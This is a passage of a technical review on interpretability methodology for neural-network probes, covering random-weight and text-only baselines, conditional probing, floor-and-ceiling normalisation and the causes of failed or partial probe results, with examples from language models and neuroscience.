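| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Word-frequency classifier without the network | 54.6% |
| Probe on the initial word vectors | 54.5% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

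The probe on layer 11 scores almost 54 percentage points above chance but 9 above the word-frequency classifier, and only those 9 points require anything beyond the words themselves. When some categories are more common than others, the equivalent of chance is the score for always giving the most common answer.

The shuffled-label control repeats the procedure after randomly reassigning the labels of the training examples, which destroys any link between activations and labels. If the probe still beat chance, something would be wrong with the procedure, for instance because the researcher might have picked the best of many layers by their test scores. This control is a weaker check than Hewitt and Liang's random tags, which a probe could memorise, and the word-frequency classifier would also pass it.

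### The same network with random weights

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time, which tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests, found some whose activity appeared to predict the emotions. If researchers run 1,000 tests at the 5% level and no real effect exists, about 50 will come out positive. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests.

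*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tests a BERT model with all its weights randomised. The researchers gave the network 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

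Correcting for multiple comparisons removes these weak correlations, but it can't remove an effect that is well above chance but no larger than in a random network. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so the average of a sentence's word vectors contains information about which words are in the sentence. A probe trained on enough examples can use this information to learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews. This result would be statistically sound, but it wouldn't show that the network had learned about sentiment.

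*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four failures that need different remedies. Estimation error includes missing statistical corrections and results that change with the sample or random seed. Misspecification means even the best explanation of the assumed form fits badly, as with linear probes for black and white discs. Non-identifiability means incompatible explanations fit equally well, which also happens with causal methods. The fourth failure is a mismatch between the measurement and the claim, such as reporting decodability as evidence that the network computes something. Statistical corrections address estimation error, and comparisons with random networks address much of the mismatch. Neither resolves non-identifiability, which the paper presents as the deeper problem.

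To make the comparison with random networks a formal test, the researchers train the same kind of probe on $B$ randomised copies of the network and compute

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

where $T$ is the probe's score on the trained network and $T_b$ its score on copy $b$. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 it is 1/21, which is still below 0.05.

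They applied this test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random copies each time. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat chance, but none differed significantly from the random copies. Training may still have made a difference, since the probes had only 1,000 sentences and the trained network's advantage grew towards the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

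The third probe predicted the coordinates of places from a small language model's representations of their names. The researchers kept the trained word vectors of the model, Pythia-160M, and randomised only the layers above them. The probe's $R^2$ was about 0.45 on the word vectors alone and about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training those layers had added some spatial information or made it easier to read.

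The paper also suggests comparisons that take less compute, including random rotations of the activations. Random rotations are of little use for linear probes. If the weights $W$ work for $h$ and $Q$ is a rotation, the weights $WQ^\top$ work equally well for $Qh$.

How well a probe performs on a random network depends on the target variable. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors but replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. The table compares probe accuracy on the word vectors and on the first layer above them.

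| Target variable | Word vectors | Random layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.9% | 90.3% | 94.0% |
| Type of phrase | 75.9% | 77.6% | 86.4% |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 89.9% | 90.7% | 92.9% |

A random layer can still mix a word's vector with those of its neighbours, which often helps to identify the word's part of speech. The random layer achieved about two thirds of the trained layer's improvement for parts of speech, but only about a sixth for types of phrase. But mixing does not always help. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) found that probes on two randomised multilingual models did better than always guessing the most common answer, but far worse than probes on the trained models. Disturbing the input changed the accuracy of the probes on the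 randomised models by less than one percentage point, which fits the view that random models mainly provide the word's identity.

Training can also make almost no difference to a probe's score. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) probed SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules by combining purchasable ingredients through known chemical reactions. Linear probes predicted a molecule's size with an $R^2$ of 0.996 and its drug-likeness with 0.59. Classification probes fell to chance level when the labels were shuffled, so the scores were not due to luck.

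They then ran the same probes on an untrained network with the same architecture. On each of the eleven properties, the untrained network either scored slightly higher than the trained one or fell within 0.036 of it. For drug-likeness, the untrained network scored 0.581 and the trained network scored 0.586. The properties follow from the structure of the molecule, which the network receives as input, and even random layers preserve enough of that structure for a linear probe to predict them. They tried only one random network, but the differences are so small that others would probably give the same result.

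SynFlowNet still learned something from training, since only the trained network can design molecules that score well and that chemists could make. A S and colleagues conclude that their probes are insensitive to whatever training achieved. A comparison with random weights tests whether training made a variable more decodable, but a network can learn to use a variable without making it more decodable.

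### What the input already gives away

Another way to test how much a probe's score depends on the network is to compare it with the score of a classifier that doesn't use the network. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it scores higher than both always guessing the most common answer and a classifier that sees only the text of the question. The classifier counts words and pairs of words, giving less weight to those that occur in many questions.

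*Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) used linear probes to predict which of six levels of thinking a question requires, from recalling a fact to creating something new. The probes reached 90% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for chance. But a classifier using only word frequencies reached 73%, presumably because words such as "define" and "design" often indicate the level. The activations therefore offer more than word frequencies, but the 17-point difference could still come from word order or other features of the text that the classifier ignored.

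In *Before the Choice* (2026), researchers tried to decode information about the option that a language model had not chosen. On paired test items, the probe scored 0.020, while a baseline that used no activations, only seven features of the text and the model's actual choice, scored 0.195.

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can be misleading because the two may succeed on different parts of the problem. Suppose the target has four equally likely values, determined by two independent bits. The baseline $B$ contains the first bit and the activations $h$ contain the second. Either one alone allows 50% accuracy, so the difference is zero, even though using both allows 100%.

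Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed giving the baseline to both probes:

$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{Perf}([B; h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; 0])$$

The brackets mean that the probe receives both vectors, and the zeros replace the activations. In the two-bit example, the gain is 50 percentage points. If performance is the negative of the average loss, the gain estimates how much usable information the activations add to the baseline for that family of probes.

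Hewitt and Liang suspected that ELMo's first contextual layer does better than the second on parts of speech only because words are easier to identify from it. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with conditional probing. Measured by subtraction, the first layer added 0.20 bits to the initial word vectors and the second added 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent difference came from information the word vectors already contained.

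When a baseline score was subtracted from the probe's score, information about parts of speech appeared to decay in RoBERTa's later layers. Conditional probing showed that the decay mostly affected information the word vectors already provided, while information from the context lasted into much deeper layers. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods showed the same pattern across layers.

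### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Even a conditional gain has no fixed scale. A gain of 0.2 is impressive if the best possible gain is 0.25 and modest if it is 0.8. Garg therefore places each score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best score that a stated set of simple inputs $O$ allows, and the ceiling is the best that the full input $I$ allows. For a numerical target $T$,

$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

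Each fraction is the share of the target's variance that remains unexplained. The difference between ceiling and floor is the headroom, and the normalised score is the part of it that the probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A probe can score below the floor, which makes $U$ negative. "Floor" means only that lower scores are not evidence of anything beyond the simple inputs.

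Garg applied this to scGPT, a model trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. The target depends on both technical noise, which one can estimate from how thoroughly each cell was sequenced, and biological variation, which the model has to infer. On one dataset the probe scored 0.81 and on another only 0.57. But the floor was 0.60 on the first and 0.13 on the second, with a ceiling of about 0.97 on both:

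$$U_1 = \frac{0.81 - 0.60}{0.97 - 0.60} \approx 0.57, \qquad U_2 = \frac{0.57 - 0.13}{0.97 - 0.13} \approx 0.52$$

The probes therefore recovered similar shares of what the simple inputs left unexplained, despite the large difference in raw scores.

Headroom can vanish in two ways, which Garg demonstrates with small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies. Each study reports an estimate of the same effect and a sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$. The true effects also vary between studies, with a variance $\tau^2$ that the network does not see. The target is the total precision of the studies:

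$$T = \log \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

If the sampling variances are much larger than $\tau^2$, they almost determine the target by themselves, so the floor rises to the ceiling. If the reported estimates are too noisy to reveal $\tau^2$, the ceiling falls to the floor, because even a perfect reader of the input could not work out the part of the target that depends on $\tau^2$.

When Garg tested the largest network on noisier studies than those in its training data, the probe's $R^2$ for this target fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the data were less informative, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. The network still captured a similar share of the available information, with $U$ rising from 0.78 to 0.82. The drop in $R^2$ could be mistaken for a worse representation, and conditional probing alone would not have corrected that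 mistake, since the gain over the floor roughly halved.

Neuroscientists also use a ceiling, but for a different purpose. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, describe the noise ceiling as the limit that measurement noise places on predictions of brain activity. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* estimates it by showing people each image three times. Variation between responses to the same image counts as noise, and the rest counts as signal. The best possible $R^2$ for a single response is then

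$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

Differences between people can lower the ceiling too. *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones* estimates upper and lower bounds on the ceiling by comparing each person's pattern with the group average, first with that person included in the average and then without.

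The noise ceiling limits predictions of activity, whereas Garg's ceiling limits predictions of the target variable. An artificial network that always responds identically to the same input has a noise ceiling of 1, but Garg's ceiling can still be far below 1 if the input contains little information about the target. In brain data, Garg's ceiling is not a strict limit, because brain activity may contain information the experimenters did not measure.

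### Four published claims against a floor

Garg computed floors for four well-known sets of probes on language models and Othello-GPT. The analysis is a single-author preprint, and its results depend on which simple inputs the floor may use. The ceiling for Othello is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. Garg could not estimate the ceiling for the language models and set it to 1, which can only lower a positive $U$. A better reading of the simple inputs would raise the floor and also lower $U$, so the values are approximate.

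For the black/white board in Othello, tracking who placed each disc and ignoring captures gives a floor of 0.80. The linear probe scores 0.74, which is below that floor. Adding the activations to the placement information didn't improve a linear prediction either (the gain was −0.001). For the mine/yours board, a linear probe scores 0.99 against a floor of 0.81, recovering 92% of the headroom. Both probes use activations from the same network, so a negative $U$ is evidence against a particular probe hypothesis, not evidence that the network lacks a representation of the board.

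The result for the nonlinear black/white probe depends heavily on the choice of floor. Its accuracy of 0.89 recovers 72% of the headroom if the floor uses only the square's position and the move number, but 45% if the floor also uses who placed each disc. Garg trained this probe on fewer positions than Li and colleagues used for theirs, which reached 98.3% accuracy, so 45% probably underestimates what the network represents.

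The claim about geography comes from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They ran place names through Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations at the last token. They also trained probes to predict the dates of historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines. Probes with a hidden layer did little better than the linear ones, which suggests the information is available in linear form.

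Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that a probe could produce a map that the model does not have. If the activations contain a separate direction for each country, a linear probe can give each direction a weight equal to that country's latitude. It would then place every city at the centre of its country, and the geography would come from the probe's training labels. They tested for this by leaving out one country at a time and, for each place in it, measuring the share of other places whose predictions landed closer to the correct location than that place's own prediction. Leaving out the country raised this error from 0.071 to 0.164 for the largest model, still well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but not at the right coordinates. They call this weak evidence for a learned map, because the model might have directions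 for regions that cross national borders.

Garg's floor for these probes uses only the spelling of the name, in pieces of two to four characters. The scores are $R^2$.

| Target | Spelling floor | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B | Headroom recovered by 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 75% |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 4% |
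| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 58% |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 86% |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 54% |

Spelling explains a large part of the worldwide score, but far from all. The evidence for the New York claim is much weaker. Many of the city's place names contain a borough or a number, and the larger model's score is within the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that sufficiently large models might form detailed maps of individual cities, but a larger model might just make better use of these clues. Their own test supports this explanation, since the error for New York rose to 0.433 when they left out a whole borough. The worldwide floor of 0.61 is also well above the 0.45 from Pythia's word vectors. The two figures come from different procedures, but they suggest that a model can outscore a random network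 without outscoring spelling alone.

For truth probes, the baseline score depends on whether the probe has to transfer to another dataset. On Marks and Tegmark's comparisons of numbers, a classifier that sees only the wording scores 0.97–0.99, so a probe trained and tested on those statements shows little about truth. But when the same kind of classifier is trained on the comparisons and tested on Spanish vocabulary, it scores 0.49, while the published probes score 0.97. The transfer result therefore rules out wording as an explanation, but not common belief or other properties that vary with truth in both datasets.

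The last claim concerns how a chatbot represents its user. Chen and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-Chat to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with accuracies of 0.94–0.98. Classifiers that saw only the text of the conversation scored 0.92–0.98, and all four probe scores were within the confidence intervals of these text-only classifiers. A second set of probes, which Chen and colleagues used to steer the model, scored lower than the text-only classifiers.

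These conversations leave a probe almost no room to outscore the word classifiers, because language models wrote them to reveal the user's attributes. Some of the clues come from the writing style of the model that played the user. When Garg trained the word classifiers on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested them on those by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to 0.76–0.90. The probe scores therefore leave open whether the chatbot models its users. A test would need conversations in which the wording gives no direct clue to the attribute but the chatbot could still infer it.

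## When a probe fails or partly succeeds

A low score can come from the network, the probe or the measurements, so by itself it is weak evidence that a variable is absent. For example, Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, studied face patches, small regions of the macaque brain whose neurons respond mainly to faces. They trained classifiers to predict whose face a monkey was seeing and from what angle, using either single-neuron recordings or fMRI scans. The classifiers could predict the angle from both kinds of data in every patch. Neurons in the anterior patches also strongly encoded the person's identity, but the classifiers could not predict it from fMRI, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the scans alone that identity was absent there.

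*Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI* (Dubois, 2013) describes an earlier version of the experiment, which used four men's faces seen from five angles. Recordings from 159 neurons in AM, the most anterior patch, identified the man almost perfectly, but scans of two monkeys at 1 mm resolution gave no significant result for identity there. The scans were good enough to pick up the viewing angle, and they also reproduced the neurons' mistakes. In a neighbouring patch, AL, both kinds of data tended to confuse left and right profiles.

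In AL, neurons within 1 mm of each other tended to prefer the same viewing angle but not the same person, so a voxel averages away most of the differences between people. Sparseness does not explain the failure there, because slightly fewer AL neurons took part in coding the angle than the identity. Noise does not explain it either, since the signal from AM in one monkey was about as clear as the signals that revealed the angle in the other. The arrangement of neurons explains the results in AL better than those in AM, where neighbouring neurons shared both kinds of preference only weakly and fMRI still revealed the angle. Comparing fMRI with single-neuron recordings from different animals also assumes that their face patches work alike. According to a blog post by Neuroskeptic, *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?*, only one monkey in the published study provided both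 kinds of data.

Researchers can measure every unit in an artificial network individually, which avoids the problems of coarse measurement and small samples. Identity decoding was much less accurate when Dubois had only 28 AM neurons from one of the scanned monkeys. Researchers can still lose information from an artificial network, for example by averaging activations over a whole sentence or keeping only the directions in which activations vary most. The remaining causes of failure apply to both artificial networks and brains.

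### The wrong form

Suppose a network places the seven days evenly around a circle. Day $k$, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, has the activations

$$h_k = (\cos\theta_k,\ \sin\theta_k), \qquad \theta_k = \frac{2\pi k}{7}$$

A linear probe for the sine and cosine only has to copy the activations, so its $R^2$ is 1. A linear probe for $k$ has to fit a weighted sum of the two coordinates. For $n$ evenly spaced points, the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1/2, so

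$$R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(k, \cos\theta_k)^2 + \mathrm{Cov}(k, \sin\theta_k)^2}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(k)}$$

The covariances are $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12\cot(\pi/n)$, and the variance of $k$ is $(n^2-1)/12$. Substituting these gives

$$R^2 = \frac{6}{(n^2-1)\,\sin^2(\pi/n)}$$

For seven days this is $6/(48 \times 0.188) \approx 0.66$, and for twelve months it is $6/(143 \times 0.067) \approx 0.63$. With more and more points it approaches $6/\pi^2 \approx 0.61$. The best linear probe for the days is $\hat{k} = 3 - \cos\theta_k - 2.08\sin\theta_k$, which gives these predictions:

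| Day | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Prediction | 2.00 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 3.00 | 4.80 | 5.25 | 4.00 |

A score of 0.66 could mean that the network represents the day imprecisely or that the probe has the wrong form. The errors suggest the second explanation, because they are largest for Monday and Sunday, where the numbering jumps, and zero for Thursday. Noise in the activations would affect all the days about equally. Plotting a probe's errors against the true value is therefore a simple test for the wrong form.

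In real activations, the seven points for the days of the week rarely lie exactly in a plane. If they are in general position in a space of six or more dimensions, a linear probe can assign them any seven numbers exactly. A probe with access to all the activations could therefore score close to 1 for the day number by giving large weights to small departures from the circle. The network could have a precise, roughly circular representation of the days whether the probe scored 0.66 or close to 1.

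In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circular representations of days and months in language models without specifying either variable in advance. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time, and grouped similar directions together. In some groups, the activations formed a circle with the days or months in calendar order.

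They then trained circular probes on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". If $\alpha_j$ is the number of the day named in prompt $j$, the probe minimises

$$\sum_j \left\lVert P\,W h_j - \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi\alpha_j}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi\alpha_j}{7}\right)\right\rVert^2$$

where $W$ keeps the five directions in which the activations vary most and $P$ is what the probe learns. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and 125 of the 144 similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. Moving the activations to another day's point on the circle, with everything else set to its average, changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire layer, at least in early layers. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 questions correctly, so having a circular representation does not mean that a model can calculate with it.

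A circle is at least easy to see in a plot. The concentric code that Csordás and colleagues (2024) found in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, is harder to spot, because it depends on the size of the activations instead of their direction. As a simplified example, suppose a network stores two yes-or-no items, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each $+1$ or $-1$, along one direction:

$$h = s_1 + 0.1\,s_2$$

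The four possible values of $h$ are $-1.1$, $-0.9$, $0.9$ and $1.1$. The sign of $h$ gives the first item. The second item is $+1$ when $h$ is $-0.9$ or $1.1$ and $-1$ when $h$ is $-1.1$ or $0.9$, so a linear probe for it almost completely fails, with an $R^2$ of only $0.01/1.01 \approx 0.01$. But $h$ stores the second item perfectly, since subtracting the first item from $h$ and taking the sign of the remainder always recovers it.

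To test whether a probe has the wrong form, researchers can fit several families of probe to the same activations, including probes that assume any specific shapes the variable suggests. A general probe with a hidden layer is not enough on its own, because it may need far more data to learn a shape than a probe that already assumes it.

### The wrong variable

Changing a probe's labels can help as much as changing its form, as it did in Othello. Numbers are more complicated, because researchers have read them from language models in several ways, each with partial success.

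Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave LLaMA-2 and Mistral models addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. They trained linear probes to predict $\log_2 x$ for each number $x$. The $R^2$ was high in every layer, but fewer than half of each layer's predictions were within 1% of the true number.

These results are compatible because the numbers vary so much in size. If all lengths are equally common and numbers of each length are spread evenly, length alone explains about 99% of the variance in $\log_2 x$. A probe could therefore reach an $R^2$ of about 0.99 by counting digits. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the predictions did mostly follow the length. The target has a standard deviation of 8.6, so even an $R^2$ of 0.999 would leave a typical error of about $8.6 \times \sqrt{0.001} \approx 0.27$ in $\log_2 x$, or about 20% in the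 number itself.

Zhu and colleagues also tried probes with a hidden layer of 256 units, which did no better than the linear probes. They took this as evidence that the encoding is linear or nearly so. However, if the models store digits separately, a probe with a hidden layer would have to learn to read up to ten digits and combine them into a logarithm, from about 7,200 training examples. Its failure to improve on the linear probe is therefore weak evidence against the models storing digits separately.

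In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) considered digit representations because of the mistakes models made. When Llama 3 8B added several numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. A model that added approximate magnitudes would more often give an answer close in value to the right one. Llama 3 8B was also no less accurate at comparing two numbers that differed only in the last digit (94%) than two that differed only in the hundreds digit (92%).

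Levy and Geva trained a separate circular probe for each decimal digit, using 1,800 of the numbers from 1 to 2,000 and testing on the other 200. These probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Llama 3 has a single token for each number up to 999, so the input does not spell out the digits and the model has to learn them. Accuracy in other bases was typically no higher than 20%, although it was somewhat higher in base 5. A probe that placed all 2,000 numbers around one circle was right less than 1% of the time.

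The single-circle probe has to be far more precise than the base-10 probe. Neighbouring numbers on a circle of 2,000 are 0.18 degrees apart, so an error of 0.09 degrees is enough to give the wrong number, whereas a base-10 probe can be off by up to 18 degrees and still give the right digit. The single circle's failure therefore does not show that the activations lack an approximate magnitude. Comparing base 10 with bases such as 9 and 11 is fairer, because their digits are about as far apart, and this comparison supports decimal digits.

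Editing the activations also only partly succeeded. Moving a digit to the opposite side of its circle should change it by 5, for example turning 375 into 325. When Levy and Geva made such edits in Llama 3, the model gave exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases, compared with 0.1% for a random replacement. About half the results came close. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may have other representations of the number, or that some of the information had already moved elsewhere before the edit.

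One possibility is that magnitude and digits are parts of the same structure. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) described a helix in language models that add two-digit numbers. In its simplest form, a helix combines a straight line with a circle:

$$h(x) = x\,u + \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi x}{10}\right)v + \sin\left(\tfrac{2\pi x}{10}\right)w$$

If the directions $u$, $v$ and $w$ are perpendicular, a linear probe can read the magnitude along $u$ and a circular probe can read the last digit from $v$ and $w$. Suppose noise makes the magnitude uncertain by 3 or 4 either way. A magnitude reading of 49 and a last digit of 7 then still identify 47, because 37 and 57 are too far away. A structure like this, with more circles for the other digits, could explain why the linear probes found the approximate size and the circular ones found the exact number, but neither experiment tested for it.

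### The wrong layer or token position

A probe for the right variable in the right form can still perform poorly if it is applied before the network has computed the variable, or where the network no longer stores it. Levy and Geva left out the earliest layers because a model needs several layers to combine the tokens of a multi-token number. In LLaMA-2-7B, Zhu and colleagues' probes tracked the length in the first layer, predicted the value well around layer 10, and gave noisier predictions again in late layers.

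A probe that fails at one token position can succeed at another. Zhu and colleagues could read the value of an input number at every later position, but less well at the last one, where the model prepares its answer. When they replaced activations at the non-number tokens before the last one with those from a run on a different number, the answer barely changed, so the model appears to keep copies of the value that it doesn't use.

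Reusing a probe at a different layer can also produce a false negative. Engels and colleagues used a circular probe trained on layer 8 of Mistral 7B to edit the day at layer 6, and it had almost no effect. The original answer's score minus the new answer's score averaged 0.029. A probe that used the plane found by the sparse autoencoder, also from layer 8, brought this difference down to −2.32, so the model now favoured the new answer. The circle was present at layer 6, but the first probe's weights had fitted details specific to layer 8.

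A probe may fail because it was trained at the wrong layer or position. Researchers can detect this by training a new probe at every layer and each plausible position, as long as they choose the best probe on one set of examples and report its score on another.

### Too little data

A simple model shows how far a shortage of examples can lower a score. Suppose two equally common classes have activations in $d$ dimensions, with a variance of 1 in every direction around each class average, and the averages are a distance $2m$ apart. A probe that estimates the difference between the averages from $n$ examples has an accuracy of about

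$$\Phi\left(\frac{m^2}{\sqrt{m^2 + d/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term $d/n$ comes from errors in the estimated direction, and it disappears as $n$ grows. The table uses $d = 4{,}096$, a common size for language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Training examples | Clear variable ($m = 2$) | Fainter variable ($m = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72% | 56% |
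| 1,000 | 92% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 98% | 84% |

The network is the same in every row. With 100 training examples, the fainter variable scores only 6 percentage points above chance, and a test on 200 held-out examples could easily miss that, since its standard error is about 3.5 points. Penalizing large weights and reducing the number of dimensions can help, but only if they suit the variable. For example, keeping only the five directions with the most variance would remove a variable that lies in the sixth.

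Researchers can check for this cause by training the probe on growing portions of the data and plotting the held-out score. If the curve is still rising at the end, the final score is a lower limit on what the same kind of probe could reach with more data.

### Too narrow a range of inputs

A network may compute a variable only when the task requires it. *Multi-Voxel Decoding and the Topography of Maintained Information During Visual Working Memory* (Lee and Baker, 2016) reviews experiments in which people kept an image in mind while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Researchers could often decode the remembered direction of motion from visual cortex but not from parietal or frontal areas, which seemed to show that only visual cortex stores such memories. But decoding succeeded in parietal cortex with other material, such as colour patterns defined by their spatial layout. In other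 experiments, researchers decoded remembered positions from both parietal and frontal areas.

Lee, Baker and others kept the objects the same and changed the task. When people had to remember what an object looked like, its identity was decodable from visual areas in the occipital and temporal lobes but not from prefrontal cortex. When they had to remember its name or category, the result reversed. Either task alone would have suggested that one of the two regions did not store the object. The equivalent test for a language model keeps the text that contains the variable, changes the question that follows, and probes at positions after the question.

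A narrow range of values can also lower $R^2$, even if the network and the size of the probe's errors stay the same. For numbers of 2 to 10 digits, a typical error of 0.27 in $\log_2 x$ gives an $R^2$ of 0.999. The same error gives about 0.90 for numbers that all have the same length. For numbers between 500 and 600, $R^2$ would be below zero because the errors would exceed the spread of $\log_2 x$. Researchers can detect this effect by comparing the errors in their original units or by repeating the test over a wider range.

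### Real absence

The remaining explanation is that the network does not represent the variable. The network's behaviour can sometimes rule this out immediately. If a model reliably answers questions about a variable, the information must reach the output in some form. For example, Lee and colleagues note that language models had learned the relation between companies and chief executives well, so the failure of linear maps to capture it does not mean the knowledge was missing.

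A model's poor answers are weaker evidence of absence, because the model might hold the information without using it. An unlimited probe could find almost any property of the input, so a useful claim of absence, like a claim of presence, has to specify the form of representation, the part of the network and the inputs it covers.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, made such a claim about the circle of days. Engels and colleagues had found that in Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously, with hours between the days. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences combining 22 clock times with the seven days. The time of day moved the activations at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60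 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

The time of day was the largest source of variation in the activations, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle, so a probe restricted to that plane would have missed nearly all of it.

Gupta and colleagues then used prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the day's activations up to halfway towards the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Changes of the same size along a direction that lies outside the circle and separates early from late moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This positive control, a test of the method on an effect known to exist, shows that an edit of this size can change the predicted hour, so the size of the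 edits alone doesn't explain the near-zero effect along the circle.

The researchers also looked for other meanings between the days. Sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved the activations towards the centre of the circle instead of along the arc between the two days. In about 33,000 excerpts from the web, the activations at first seemed to fill the gaps between days. Most of this spread came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. After they subtracted that shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

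These results suggest that these models, at least, represent the days as seven separate states arranged in a circle rather than as a continuous ring. Days of the week are discrete, so the same may not hold for a continuous concept such as colour, which Gupta and colleagues leave for future work. They also describe recent findings that circular arrangements can arise from statistical regularities in the training data, and that a model may arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle in its calculations. A circular probe with an $R^2$ of 1 at the seven days is therefore evidence of how those seven points are arranged, but not of what lies between them or how the model uses them.

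### Standards for claiming absence

A positive control should be as similar as possible to the variable that wasn't detected. In one example from Dubois's thesis, the control failed. Neurons respond less when a stimulus is repeated, so a patch that distinguishes between people should respond more strongly to a series of different people's faces than to one person's face repeated. In two monkeys, Dubois found no consistent effect of changing the person. But changing the viewing angle had no consistent effect either, although other data showed that the patches encode it. Dubois concluded that the experiment probably lacked the power to detect either effect. Without the viewing angle as a comparison, the identity result could have been mistaken for evidence that the patches don't encode identity.

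If no suitable natural variable is available, researchers can plant one. For a yes-or-no label $y = \pm 1$, they add a small vector to each recorded activation vector:

$$h' = h + a\,y\,v$$

Here $v$ is a chosen direction and $a$ controls the strength. They then train the probe on $h'$ and find the smallest $a$ at which it reliably detects the planted variable. If the probe reliably detects planted variables that an ideal linear probe could read with 70% accuracy, its failure on the original activations is evidence against a linear representation that is at least as easy to read. The researchers should try several directions, because a variable is harder to detect where the activations already vary a lot. They also need to plant a circle to learn whether a circular probe would have found one.

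An upper bound on probe accuracy is more useful than a report that a score did not differ significantly from chance. With 50% accuracy on 1,000 held-out examples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 53%. That interval covers only the probe the researchers trained, and a better-trained probe or one with a different form might score much higher. A justified claim of absence therefore needs results from several families of probe, each with enough data to detect an effect of a stated size. Researchers might report, for example, that at layers 10 to 20, over a stated set of prompts, they found no variable that the best possible linear or circular probe could read with more than 70% accuracy. Readers can then see which forms and layers remain untested.

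## Comparing rival hypotheses about the same activations

Even a perfect probe score can leave several hypotheses open. Suppose a linear classifier identifies the day of the week from a network's activations without error. The network might arrange the days along a straight line, around a circle or in seven unrelated directions. The classifier can be perfect in all three cases, so its score doesn't help to choose between them.

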